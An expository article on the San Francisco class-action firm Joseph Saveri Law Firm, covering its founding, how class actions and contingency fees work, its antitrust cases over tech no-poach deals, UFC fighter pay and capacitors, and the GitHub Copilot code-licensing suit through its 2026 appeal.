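# The Joseph Saveri Law Firm: its founding, antitrust cases and move into AI litigation

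## How the firm was founded and how a class-action practice works

The Joseph Saveri Law Firm in San Francisco brings class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group with the same legal complaint. Joseph Saveri opened the firm in May 2012 after twenty years at Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein, another San Francisco firm that represents plaintiffs. Its main field is antitrust, the law against cartels, monopolies and other restraints on competition. In November 2022, the firm and Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, filed an early class action over generative AI against the makers of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The firm has since sued several other AI developers. It now operates as Saveri Law Firm, LLP, and is separate from Saveri & Saveri, an older San Francisco firm.

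### From the family firm to a new one

Saveri's father and uncle, Richard and Guido Saveri, started Saveri & Saveri in 1959 and practised antitrust law alongside another San Francisco lawyer, Joseph L. Alioto. The modern federal rule on class actions, Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, dates from 1966. According to Guido Saveri's obituary on Dignity Memorial, two of his early cases led to the rule, though a family tribute is weak evidence for that.

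Joseph Saveri heard about such cases at the dinner table but never worked at the family firm, according to Glynn's magazine profile *'Me Against the World'* (2025). He earned a law degree in 1987 and joined McCutchen, Doyle, Brown & Enersen, where he mostly defended companies. In 1992 he moved to Lieff Cabraser to represent plaintiffs. He became a partner there in 1994, founded its antitrust and intellectual property group, and rose to managing partner. He says the firm grew from 20 lawyers in San Francisco to 60 in five cities while he was there.

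Saveri gave notice at Lieff Cabraser in April 2012, during preparations for a price-fixing trial against Toshiba. No colleague had yet agreed to leave with him. He hoped to keep working with the firm on the cases he had been running there, but the two sides were still settling the details, according to *Saveri Leaving Lieff Cabraser to Start Own Firm* (The Recorder, 2012).

The launch announcement, issued under the name Saveri Law Firm, listed three cases that Saveri would "continue to lead": a suit accusing Apple, Google and other technology companies of agreeing not to recruit each other's staff, a California case over payments that delayed a cheaper version of the antibiotic Cipro, and a price-fixing case against makers of titanium dioxide, a white pigment. A lawyer who changes firms does not automatically keep cases, because the client hired the old firm and the judge appointed it to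 lead. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* in a later dispute over fees, Saveri returned to the titanium dioxide case on 1 June 2012 on behalf of a different client, a colour manufacturer called Breen, and his firm became one of the lead firms on 7 August. The firm had joined the leadership of the technology case in May, so within three months of opening it held a leading role in two large cases that were already under way. The titanium dioxide case brought it about $10 million after a settlement in 2013.

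### How a class action proceeds

A class action begins with a complaint, in which the named plaintiffs describe the wrong and propose a class, such as everyone who bought a certain component directly from certain manufacturers between two dates. Several law firms often file nearly identical complaints within weeks of one another. The judge then merges the cases and appoints interim lead counsel, the lawyers who run the litigation until the class is certified. Firms compete hard for this role because lead counsel set the strategy and assign the work, and the fees go to the firms that do it.

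The defendants usually respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the complaint describes nothing unlawful even if every fact in it is true, or that it offers too few facts to be plausible. Many cases end here. Davis and Clark (2026), in *2025 Antitrust Annual Report*, counted 158 federal antitrust class actions that defendants won outright between 2009 and 2025. Defendants won 106 of these on the written claims alone, on average 1.8 years after filing, and only nine at trial.

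If the complaint survives, the case moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath in depositions. Discovery accounts for most of the time and much of the cost. Saveri told the Daily Journal, in its profile *Joseph R. Saveri* (2025), that class actions took two and a half to three years when he started in 1992 and now take almost twice as long. He blamed judges who hold back discovery until they have ruled on the complaint, followed by long fights over discovery and certification. He has an interest in faster cases, but outside data support his estimate of their current length. In Davis and Clark's data, an antitrust class settlement typically won final approval about 5.4 years after the complaint, and 57% took five years or more.

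Class certification is the judge's decision that the case may go ahead for the whole group. Under Rule 23, the plaintiffs must show that the class is too large for its members to join the suit one by one, that the members' claims raise common questions, that the named plaintiffs' claims are typical, and that they and their lawyers will represent everyone adequately. If the class seeks damages, the plaintiffs must normally also show that the common questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is a better way to resolve the dispute than separate suits.

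*The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), a podcast from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies, discusses a recent example from college tennis. Players challenged limits on the prize money they could accept. The National Collegiate Athletic Association objected that most of them were not good enough to win much, which would have made each player's loss a separate question. The judge certified the class anyway because the same rules bound every player, so whether those rules were legal was one question for all of them. In price-fixing and wage cases, economists for the two sides tend to disagree over whether a single statistical model can show that nearly everyone in the class lost money.

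On the same podcast, one of the lawyers said that antitrust class actions "either shatter, vaporize, or end up getting monetized" at certification. A worker who lost a few thousand dollars cannot sensibly pay for an antitrust suit, and a company facing three such workers has little to fear. Once a judge certifies the class, the company faces every worker's claim in a single trial, and US antitrust law triples the damages. Maatman, Riley and McConnell, in *Read the Duane Morris Antitrust Class Action Review 2026*, give the tripling as a main reason why most of these cases settle before trial. Judges granted 68% of certification motions in 2025, Claims Journal (2026) reported, but that rate covers class actions of every kind and leaves out the weak cases that judges had already dismissed. A refusal is not always final. In the technology workers' case, the judge turned down a broad class in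 April 2013 and certified a narrower one that October.

Before trial the defendants can still ask for summary judgment, a ruling that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs on the evidence. If that fails, the parties either try the case or settle it.

A class settlement binds people who never hired the lawyers and may not know that the case exists, so a judge must approve it. The parties first ask the judge for preliminary approval. Notices then go out to the class, and each member can claim a share, object, or opt out and keep the right to sue alone. The judge then holds a fairness hearing and decides whether to grant final approval. Few members opt out or object. In the technology case, 56 of the 64,466 class members opted out and 11 objected. The judge is therefore the main check on lawyers who may be tempted to accept a low offer because it guarantees their fee.

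### The money

The Saveri firm works mostly on contingency, which means it earns a fee only if the case brings in money. The fee is usually a share of the recovery, and the judge must approve it. Until then, the firm pays for the experts, the depositions and the other costs of the case.

In a hypothetical case, several employers agree to hold down pay, and 20,000 workers lose $5,000 each, or $100 million in total. Antitrust law triples damages, so a verdict could cost the employers $300 million. Two law firms take the case, spend $3 million on economists and depositions, and put in hours worth $12 million at their normal rates. If the judge refuses to certify a class, only the three named plaintiffs' claims remain, worth $15,000 in total, or $45,000 after tripling. If the judge certifies it, the employers settle for $60 million. The judge approves a fee of 30%, or $18 million, and reimbursement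 of the $3 million in costs from the settlement. The remaining $39 million comes to $1,950 per worker, before the expense of handling claims.

The two firms have then earned one and a half times their normal hourly rates. But they put in $15 million of time and cash to get back $21 million, and they get nothing if they lose, so at least 71% of such cases must succeed for them to break even.

The percentages in the example are close to the usual ones. Davis and Clark found that in the median antitrust class settlement, 30% went to the lawyers as fees and 2% to expenses, leaving 68% for the class. In settlements of $1 billion or more, the median fee fell to 14%.

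In its largest case, the Saveri firm sued manufacturers of capacitors, small electronic components that store charge, in 2014 on behalf of direct buyers, accusing the manufacturers of fixing prices. Saveri told Glynn that the lawyers took about 100 depositions, most of the documents were in Japanese, and the team hired translators and travelled to Japan several times. More than two and a half years passed before the first settlements went to the judge for approval. The lawyers then sought $3 million for costs they had advanced and $8.15 million in fees, according to the proposed *Order Granting Counsel’s Motion for Attorneys’ Fees and Reimbursement of Expenses* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

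The last settlements brought the total to $604.55 million. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re DPP Attorneys' Fees and Costs, and Service Awards* (2023), Judge James Donato approved a final $66 million in fees, which brought the lawyers' total to $187.49 million, or 31% of the recovery. He checked that total against the "lodestar", the lawyers' hours multiplied by their hourly rates, and found it was 1.81 times the lodestar of $103.8 million. The lawyers also requested $3.64 million in costs and received $2.46 million after a court-appointed auditor reviewed the bills. They proposed payments of up to $100,000 to each named plaintiff company, and Donato cut every one by at least half. He wrote the order by editing a draft the lawyers had supplied, so its praise for their work is weaker evidence than the cuts.

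Most large cases have several lead firms, which share the costs and the risk and later divide the fee. In the titanium dioxide case, they split $54.5 million by applying a multiplier to each firm's lodestar, which is its hours worked multiplied by its hourly rates. Under such a formula, each recorded hour adds to a firm's fee, so the firms have reason to check one another's timesheets closely.

In the technology workers' case, Lieff Cabraser and another firm doubted the Saveri firm's timekeeping, and Lieff Cabraser left the Saveri firm's hours out of the joint total. Saveri defended the records, although his firm had already deleted about 246 hours as wrongly billed. Judge Lucy Koh told the lead firms to review the entries one by one. They agreed to reduce the Saveri firm's lodestar from $6.31 million to $3.98 million, mainly by disregarding all of Saveri's own time, according to the U.S.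 District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions for Attorney’s Fees* (2015). The reduction was a compromise between the firms, and Koh had not found the hours to be false.

Other lawyers may want a share of the fees for bringing in the client. Criden & Love, a Florida firm, had sent a plaintiff in the titanium dioxide case to Lieff Cabraser in return for 12.5% of Lieff Cabraser's fees, and it demanded the same percentage from Saveri after he left. The Maryland court ruled that he and his firm owed nothing because they had never agreed to pay. At the hearing, a Criden & Love lawyer acknowledged that about half of the firm's revenue came from referring cases to others.

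### The firm today

The Saveri firm operated for years as the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, first as a corporation and later as a partnership, and still used that name in announcements in early 2026. It has offices on California Street in San Francisco and, since 2020, on Third Avenue in New York. The directory Best Law Firms also lists an address in Issaquah, Washington. In November 2025 the Daily Journal reported that the firm had 28 attorneys. That is small for a firm that sues the largest technology companies, which helps explain why it so often works with other firms.

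Antitrust is still the core of the practice, which also covers securities, whistleblower, consumer protection and intellectual property cases. The firm lists generative AI under its own heading on its website. Diane Rice joined as a partner in January 2026. She had been co-lead counsel in an earlier class action for freelance authors whose work appeared in electronic databases without their permission (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, 2026). Michael Buchman joined as a partner in February to expand the antitrust practice on the East Coast.

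The Joseph Saveri Law Firm advertises "over $5 billion" in settlements and resolutions on its website. The figure is the firm's own, and the wording of the claim has changed. On an early version of the site, the firm claimed over $1 billion for itself "since its opening". Later versions credited its attorneys, first with $4 billion, then with $4.7 billion and now with $5 billion. The newer wording could include cases the attorneys won elsewhere earlier in their careers. The Daily Journal first credited the whole $5 billion to the firm. A few months later, it attributed the sum to Saveri's three decades of practice, which include much of his time at Lieff Cabraser (Daily Journal, 2026).

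Davis and Clark independently credit the firm with less than half as much, $2.06 billion from 34 federal antitrust settlements between 2009 and 2025. They leave out everything outside antitrust and state cases such as Cipro, which settled for $399 million, so the true total could be higher. But they also credit each settlement in full to every lead firm, so a $333 million settlement over generic drug prices is counted for twelve firms. Of the four largest settlements in the Saveri firm's total, the firm was sole lead counsel only in the capacitors case.

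Even with Cipro added, about half of the $5 billion is unaccounted for. Much of the rest most likely comes from work before 2012, such as the $473 million in flat-panel screen settlements that Saveri worked on at Lieff Cabraser. The $5 billion is best read as a total for cases the firm's lawyers have worked on over their careers, not as money the Saveri firm has won by itself since it opened.

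## The antitrust cases over pay and prices

In most antitrust class actions, buyers accuse sellers of agreeing to charge too much, but two of the Saveri firm's largest cases concerned pay. In one, technology workers accused seven companies of agreeing not to recruit each other's employees. In the other, fighters accused the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), the largest promoter of mixed martial arts, of using its dominance of the sport to underpay them. Each case settled for several hundred million dollars after a judge rejected a smaller settlement that the lawyers had recommended.

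### The technology workers' case

Under a no-poach agreement, employers promise not to recruit or hire each other's workers. *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation* concerned six such agreements, each between two companies: Pixar and Lucasfilm, Apple and Adobe, Apple and Google, Apple and Pixar, Google and Intuit, and Google and Intel. Their terms were nearly identical. The workers argued that the six agreements formed a single conspiracy because each involved Apple's Steve Jobs or Bill Campbell. Campbell chaired Intuit, advised Google and sat on Apple's board.

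Much of the evidence came from the executives' own emails, which Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in her *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlements*. When Google tried to recruit from the team behind Apple's web browser, Jobs told Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that a single hire would mean "war". After Jobs complained in 2007 that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple employee, Google dismissed the recruiter within the hour. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, preferred to share the list of off-limits companies verbally, to avoid leaving a paper trail for a lawsuit. Edward Colligan, who ran the phone maker Palm, refused to join and told Jobs the idea was probably illegal. Jobs advised him to look at Apple's patents before making a final decision.

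The Justice Department investigated the companies' recruiting from 2009 and sued Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and others in September 2010. The companies agreed to stop making agreements not to solicit each other's employees, and a court entered the judgments against them in March 2011. The judgments gave the workers no money, but they could still seek it in a private suit.

The firm's lawyers had to explain how the agreements lowered the pay of people whom no rival had ever tried to recruit. In their account, an engineer who gets a cold call from a recruiter learns what a rival would pay. The engineer can leave, or use the offer to get a raise, and may tell colleagues, who then ask for more. The companies set pay within fixed salary ranges and tried to keep it fair between colleagues, so a large raise for one person put pressure on them to raise the pay of everyone in a similar job. They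 also compared their salaries with each other's, so higher pay at one company could spread to the rest. By stopping the calls, the lawyers argued, the companies held down pay for whole workforces.

Google's rivalry with Facebook supports this account. In 2008 Facebook's recruiters were calling Google's engineers. Campbell suggested seeking a truce, but Facebook refused. In 2010, after losing many employees to Facebook, Google gave every employee $1,000 and raised base salaries by 10% for all salaried staff, including people Facebook had never called. This was a single episode, and Google had other motives, such as offering pay that start-ups could not match.

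The companies replied that they set pay case by case and that the agreements helped them work together on products. Koh found no document linking the agreements to any joint project, and several executives admitted there was no link.

Lieff Cabraser filed the first class action on 4 May 2011, seven weeks after the government's judgments, while Saveri was still at the firm. According to Koh's (2015) fee order in *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, the firm sued on behalf of Siddharth Hariharan, then filed four more cases and brought in two other firms, Berger & Montague and Grant & Eisenhofer. The Saveri firm joined Lieff Cabraser as co-lead counsel a year later.

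Koh rejected the workers' first proposed class, which covered all salaried employees, because she was not convinced that they could prove harm to the whole group with common evidence. In October 2013 she certified a narrower class of 64,466 technical employees. The workers' main expert, the economist Edward Leamer, estimated that its members had lost $3.05 billion in pay, or about $47,500 each.

Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit had already settled for $20 million in July 2013, before the court certified the workers as a class. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled for $324.5 million in April 2014, a month before the scheduled trial. Michael Devine, one of the named plaintiffs, hired his own lawyers and objected that the amount was too low. Other class members wrote to the court, some for the settlement and some against it.

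On 8 August 2014, Koh sided with Devine, using the earlier settlement as a benchmark. Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit had paid 5% of the class's total wages and settled for $20 million. The other four companies had paid 95%, so at the same rate they would owe $380 million. If anything, she expected them to pay a higher rate, because the workers had since strengthened their case by winning certification, surviving five motions for summary judgment and keeping Leamer's testimony in the case. The companies proposed a benchmark based on headcount, which would have come to $230 million. Koh rejected it because the settlement itself divided the money by pay.

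The companies asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn her decision. The appeals court scheduled a hearing for March 2015, but in January the two sides agreed to settle for $415 million. Devine supported the new sum, and Koh gave final approval on 2 September 2015.

The two settlements came to $435 million, an average of about $6,750 per worker before fees and costs. After deductions, the average worker could expect roughly $5,770 from the larger settlement and had received $174 from the smaller one. The combined $435 million was 14% of Leamer's estimate of the workers' losses. Six class members objected that they should get more. Koh (2015) approved the larger settlement, answering that the objectors had not allowed enough for the risk and delay of a trial and that judges often approve settlements for a smaller share of the estimated loss.

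### The UFC fighters' case

Monopsony is a buyer's power over a market, such as one employer's power to hold down the pay of workers with few alternatives. *Le v. Zuffa* was a monopsony case against Zuffa, the company that runs the UFC. The Saveri firm filed it in California on 16 December 2014 for Cung Le and two other fighters, and the case moved to Nevada the next year. The firm led the case with Berger Montague, which had also worked on the technology case, and Cohen Milstein.

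The fighters claimed that Zuffa had removed their alternatives through its contracts and its purchases of rival promoters. Judge Richard Boulware of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada (2023) described both in his order certifying the class. Fighters under contract could not fight for anyone else. A contract typically ended after three bouts or 15 months, whichever came first, but the UFC chose the dates and opponents. It could drop a fighter who lost a bout, and it could extend the contract of one who was injured, turned down an opponent or won a title. For up to a year after the contract ended, it could keep the fighter by matching any rival's offer.

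Zuffa bought two competitors, the World Fighting Alliance and World Extreme Cagefighting, in 2006, and a third, Pride, in 2007. According to the fighters, the contracts and the purchases reinforced each other. A new promoter needed well-known fighters to attract an audience, but the UFC had most of them under contract. The fighters could not bargain for higher pay without a strong rival to go to. Zuffa's owners bought the UFC for $2 million in 2001 and sold it for about $4 billion in 2016.

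The fighters' economist, Hal Singer, estimated the damage using the "wage share", the percentage of the UFC's event revenue that went to the fighters. His statistical model estimated how far this share fell as the UFC put more of the market under exclusive contracts. For example, if an event brings in $10 million and the fighters receive $2 million, their share is 20%. If the model puts their share in a competitive market at 30%, their estimated loss is $1 million.

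The choice of measure mattered because the UFC's revenue had grown quickly, so fighters' pay could rise in dollars while their share of revenue fell. The UFC's economists argued for measuring pay in dollars. The UFC also objected that Singer had left some of the sport's fighters out of the model, as Maatman and McConnell reported in *Fighters Win Class Certification In Their Antitrust Wage-Suppression Battle With The UFC* (2023). Boulware rejected such criticisms when he certified the class. He rejected them again in January 2024 when he denied the UFC summary judgment, according to Maatman and McConnell's *UFC Loses Summary Judgment In Wage-Suppression Class Action Battle With MMA Fighters* (2024).

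Singer's damages estimates ranged from about $811 million to $1.6 billion. The class covered over 1,200 fighters, according to Forbes' *Judge Rebukes UFC In Antitrust Class Certification Order, Leaves Openings For Appeal* (2024). All had fought between December 2010 and June 2017.

Class certification took five and a half years. The fighters requested it in February 2018, and Boulware heard witnesses over eight days in 2019. In December 2020 he said he would certify a class, but he waited for a related appeal to end and did not issue the written order until August 2023. He refused to certify a second class, made up of fighters whose names and images the UFC had used.

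In March 2024 the two sides agreed on a $335 million settlement that would also cover *Johnson v. Zuffa*, a newer case for people who had fought since July 2017. Boulware rejected the agreement on 30 July in a short order that referred to the reasons he had given at the hearings, one of which was the amount. In June he had expressed "serious concerns" about how little the *Le* fighters would receive, according to Kevin Iole's *The $335 million UFC antitrust settlement was denied. Here’s what’s really happening* (2024).

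Boulware's other concerns mostly affected the *Johnson* fighters. At the July hearing, according to Courthouse News' *Federal judge rejects settlement in UFC monopoly lawsuits*, he asked why no active fighter was among the named plaintiffs and whether class members would understand which rights they were giving up. He also asked why the agreement did not address the UFC's arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. He also questioned the time allowed for opting out.

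The judge raised these points before the class had received formal notice and a chance to object. The former UFC fighter Sean McCorkle had already complained on social media that the lawyers and a few stars would take most of the money and leave about $10,000 for everyone else (MMA Payout, 2024).

The lawyers then settled *Le* by itself for $375 million. Boulware approved the settlement at a hearing on 6 February 2025 and in writing on 3 March. Only one fighter, the former champion Carla Esparza, filed an objection, and she later withdrew part of it, according to Cruz (2025) in *Judge Boulware approves Le-Zuffa settlement*.

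The settlement rose 12%, from $335 million to $375 million, but the *Le* fighters gained more than that because they no longer had to share the money with the *Johnson* fighters, who kept their claims. Iole put the *Le* fighters' part of the $335 million at $193.5 million after deductions. The lawyers received $115.2 million in fees from the $375 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *UFC, Fighters Get Final Approval of $375 Million Settlement* (2025). That left about $260 million before other costs.

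The settlement averages about $312,500 before fees for each of the 1,200 fighters in the class. The Saveri Law Firm's website gives an average of roughly $250,000, which is more than the $217,000 left per fighter after fees, perhaps because the firm counted only those it expected to file claims. According to a news report reposted by Cohen Milstein, 35 fighters were due more than $1 million each and about 100 were due more than $500,000, while the rest would get from about $50,000 to over $250,000. The smallest of these payments was several times what McCorkle had feared under the earlier agreement.

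The settlement came to 23% of Singer's highest estimate and 46% of his lowest. By that measure the fighters did better than the technology workers, though the two economists used different methods.

*Johnson v. Zuffa* continued separately. The UFC asked Boulware to rule out a class because the three named plaintiffs had never signed the arbitration agreements or class action waivers that bound most of the others. Law360's *Court Denies UFC's Attempt to Block Fighters' Class Cert* (2025) reports that he called the request premature in August 2025 because the plaintiffs were challenging those terms as unfair. The Saveri firm had filed *Cirkunovs v. Zuffa* that May for fighters who had signed such terms. It also filed *Davis v. Zuffa* for fighters at other promoters, arguing that the UFC's conduct lowered pay throughout the sport.

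By early 2026 the main dispute in *Johnson* was about evidence. Cruz (2026) reported in *Judge Boulware issues order Zuffa will not be happy with in Johnson* that Boulware had accused Zuffa in January of an "unfortunate pattern of obfuscation and discovery violations". In February the plaintiffs alleged that the UFC and its owners had destroyed years of evidence and tried to hide it. They asked for a default judgment, which would let them win without a trial.

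### Why lawyers may settle for too little

The technology case shows why a contingency lawyer might be tempted to accept a low offer. The lawyers planned to ask for 25% of the $324.5 million, or $81.1 million. If they had held out for the $380 million that Koh thought fair and won it, the same percentage would have brought them another $13.9 million. But they would have risked the whole $81.1 million and paid for the extra work themselves. Each worker had only about $3,750 at stake and no legal bills to pay, so a worker could more easily risk a trial.

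The lawyers gave Koh several reasons for settling. A jury might not believe in a single conspiracy, because several pairs of companies had no agreement with each other. The companies had six economists ready to attack the damages estimate. The workers' pay had risen over the previous ten years despite a weak economy, and jurors might have little sympathy for people they saw as rich. Koh accepted that these risks were substantial and that the lawyers might know of weaknesses they could not reveal. But the risks had been greater when the other three companies settled at a higher rate.

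The lawyers in the UFC case also had a possible conflict of interest because they represented both groups of fighters. In a joint settlement, every dollar for one group came from the other, and a fee based on the total would be the same however the lawyers divided it. The groups also had different needs, since most of the *Le* fighters wanted money for past bouts, while the *Johnson* group included people still working under the disputed contracts.

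One of the fighters' lawyers told Boulware that if he rejected the agreement, everyone would have to start over. The lawyer said it was among the largest settlements of its kind and that class members who contacted him only wanted to know when they would be paid. Iole, a combat sports journalist, had expected a smaller sum and disagreed with the judge. After the rejection, Eric Cramer of Berger Montague accepted that it would be better to settle the cases separately.

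The classes did better after both rejections. The technology workers gained $90.5 million in about five months, without a trial. The lawyers might not have been able to obtain the higher sums at first. In the technology case, Koh's order gave them a public minimum of $380 million to bargain with and detailed the most embarrassing evidence. The rejections also put the workers and fighters at risk of losing at trial, and the Ninth Circuit could have restored the lower technology settlement.

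After the increase, the technology lawyers again requested $81.1 million in fees, arguing that a percentage fee encourages lawyers to seek the best result. Koh instead based the fee on their hours and awarded $40 million, 2.2 times their normal rates. She gave Devine's lawyers $778,000, crediting them with helping to secure the extra money even though they had not taken part in the final negotiations.

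### Capacitors, Cipro and titanium dioxide

The technology workers' lawyers could build on a government investigation, but the fighters' lawyers had none and had to prove the UFC's market power themselves. The price-fixing case over capacitors also began with the Saveri firm's own research into the market. Several of the manufacturers later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, which made the civil claims easier to prove.

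The firm led the case alone for the direct buyers, and other lawyers represented those who bought through intermediaries. Most of the defendants settled before trial. The rest went to trial in March 2020, but the pandemic forced a mistrial that month. A second trial began in late 2021, and the last defendants settled before a verdict, bringing total settlements to $604.55 million. The direct buyers' losses were simpler to trace than those of workers who never got a call from a recruiter, because the buyers had paid for the components directly.

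Saveri's two other price cases dated from his time at Lieff Cabraser. In one, titanium dioxide manufacturers paid $163.5 million to settle with paint makers and other buyers. The Saveri firm and Lieff Cabraser were both among the lead firms.

The Cipro case concerned a reverse payment, in which a brand-name drug maker settles a patent case by paying the generic rival it accused of infringement to delay selling a cheaper drug. Barr Laboratories had challenged Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro. Under a 1997 settlement, Bayer paid Barr and its partners about $398 million, and Barr agreed not to sell its own version until the patent expired. Consumers and health plans in California argued that the companies were sharing the profits from keeping the price high. The companies answered that a valid patent entitled Bayer to keep rivals out.

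Two California courts ruled for the companies. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court revived the case and set a test for such payments. Plaintiffs must show that the settlement delays the generic drug, and that the brand-name company pays more than the value of any goods or services it receives plus the legal costs it saves by settling. If a company pays $100 million, receives services worth $10 million and saves $5 million in legal costs, the companies must explain the other $85 million. If they can't, the court may infer that the money bought delay.

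Under the test, the plaintiffs did not have to prove that Bayer's patent was invalid, which would have meant trying the old patent case again. Bayer had already settled for $74 million in 2013. The other companies settled after the ruling, bringing the total to $399 million. The Saveri firm led the case jointly with Lieff Cabraser and other firms.

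## The first AI suits, over computer code and images

The Saveri firm's first AI case grew out of a June 2022 blog post by Matthew Butterick, "This Copilot is stupid and wants to kill me." The post was about GitHub Copilot, a new tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. Copilot's makers had trained it on billions of lines of public code, including Butterick's own, and he warned that it ignored the licences on that code.

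### From the post to the first suit

Butterick had designed typefaces, run a web design company and worked at the open-source software firm Red Hat before studying law, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Billion-Dollar Copyright Battle Starts With a Font Designer*. Lawyers knew him mainly for *Typography for Lawyers*, a guide to laying out legal documents. Saveri, who likes typography, had bought one of his fonts and followed his blog. After the Copilot post, Saveri emailed to ask whether Butterick thought there might be a case. They spoke by phone several times, and by September Butterick had reactivated his long-lapsed licence to practise law in California.

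On 17 October Butterick announced online that he was investigating Copilot with Saveri and two other lawyers at the firm, Cadio Zirpoli and Travis Manfredi. Butterick and Saveri reported death threats after the announcement, which is why the coders they represented sued anonymously, as "J. Doe". The lawyers filed *Doe v. GitHub* on 3 November 2022 against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, which had developed Copilot with GitHub. They proposed a class of possibly millions of GitHub users. A week later they filed a similar suit for two more coders. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

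Butterick called the case the first US class action over the training and output of AI systems, "as far as we know", in his filing notice, *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* (2022). The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) describes the artists' suit of January 2023 as the first copyright lawsuit against generative-AI companies. Both descriptions can be right, because the programmers in the Copilot case did not allege ordinary copyright infringement.

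### Licences and missing names

Open-source programmers publish their code and let others reuse it on certain conditions, one of the most common being attribution. Judge Eric Miller (2026) explained in the appeal of *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* that anyone who copies or adapts the code must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. Butterick's notice listed 11 popular licences with such a condition, including the MIT, Apache and GPL licences.

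The coders alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without any of this information. They argued that the companies had broken the licences, which they treated as contracts. They also relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which covers copyright management information (CMI), including author names, copyright notices and licence terms. A company may not intentionally remove or alter CMI, or distribute copies of a work knowing that someone has removed the CMI without permission. The plaintiff must also show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that this would encourage or hide infringement.

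The digital rights group EFF pointed out that the coders never claimed that the new code infringed their copyright. They may have left that claim out for several reasons. The owner of a US work must normally register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few people register code they give away. The companies could also have answered an infringement claim by arguing fair use, the defence that allows some copying without permission. And a plaintiff who wins under section 1202 can collect between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proving any financial loss, which would appeal to a firm that works on contingency. If a court found one violation against each of 100,000 coders, the minimum would be $250 million.

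Judge Jon Tigar, of the federal trial court in northern California, first ruled on the complaint in May 2023. He found that the coders could sue because the companies might reproduce their code in the future. He dismissed claims of fraud, negligence, unjust enrichment, unfair competition and breach of California's privacy law, but let the coders rewrite them. He dismissed a conspiracy claim permanently, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. The main claims over the licences and the missing CMI went forward.

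### The identicality requirement

The CMI claim then ran into the identicality requirement, a disputed rule that a section 1202(b) claim needs an identical copy of the work with its CMI removed. Suppose a programmer publishes this function:

```python
# Copyright (c) 2020 Ana Ruiz. MIT License.
def average(values):
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

A company that copies the file and deletes the first line has removed CMI from an identical copy. Now suppose an AI tool produces this instead:

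```python
def average(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)
```

The code does the same thing in the same way, but one variable has a new name and there is no notice. Under the identicality requirement, Ruiz has no CMI claim over the second version. (Copyright would probably not protect a function this short, but the same reasoning applies to longer ones.)

Doe 2, one of the anonymous coders, was in much the same position. When given the first few lines of Doe 2's code, Copilot completed it with only "cosmetic" differences in wording, according to the allegations in the Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc.* (2024). Tigar dismissed the CMI claim that January but let the coders try again. In June he dismissed it for good because they had not given a "single example" of an identical copy. He let the contract claims continue.

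Under a strict requirement, a company could strip the author's name from a program and escape the law by renaming a variable. Without that limit, a programmer who wrote something similar to existing code and left off the original author's notice might face a claim. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a Stanford law review note, describes section 1202 as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its CMI too. John Lee argues in *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article from the technology industry association CCIA, that the section only forbids removing CMI and creates no duty to add it to a new work.

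### The appeal

Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (2025) reported that Tigar agreed to let the coders appeal the CMI ruling before the rest of the case ended, and that the Ninth Circuit accepted the appeal on 19 December 2024. Boies Schiller Flexner, a larger litigation firm, joined the Saveri firm and Butterick in representing the coders, and one of its lawyers, Jesse Panuccio, argued the appeal. The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations filed a brief supporting the coders, since a broad reading of section 1202(b) could also have helped writers.

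In their opening brief, the coders argued that the text, context and purpose of section 1202(b) did not require an identical copy (*Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025*). Microsoft and OpenAI replied that the coders had alleged only hypothetical injuries (Weld, *Microsoft, OpenAI Ask 9th Circ. To Toss Coders' DMCA Claims*, 2025). At the hearing on 11 February 2026, the three judges asked where to draw the line (Bloomberg Law, *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit*, 2026).

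On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the coders. It first rejected the companies' argument that the injuries were hypothetical, finding a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce the coders' work. But Miller wrote for the court that the coders had not described any removal of CMI. By their own account, Copilot predicts the most likely next piece of code from patterns it found in training. The court concluded that Copilot therefore creates new works "that never contained that information", and that the companies had not removed anything from an existing copy.

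The appeals court considered how the tool had produced the output, rather than how closely it matched the original, as Tigar had. In the example above, even if Copilot had returned Ruiz's function word for word, she would still have had to give facts showing that someone removed her notice from a copy. A close match can be evidence of that, as CCIA acknowledges, so the ruling does not protect every AI company that leaves out an author's name. But it makes near-verbatim output much less useful to plaintiffs than the coders had hoped.

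The coders also argued that the companies removed the notices earlier, while preparing code for training. At the hearing, Panuccio said the companies stripped CMI both in training and in output, according to a report quoted by Copyhype (2026). The judges refused to consider the training theory because the coders had not raised it clearly enough before. That theory might have fared better than the one about output, because a company that deletes notices from downloaded files is altering existing copies. The Ninth Circuit has not rejected it, so plaintiffs in other cases can still try it.

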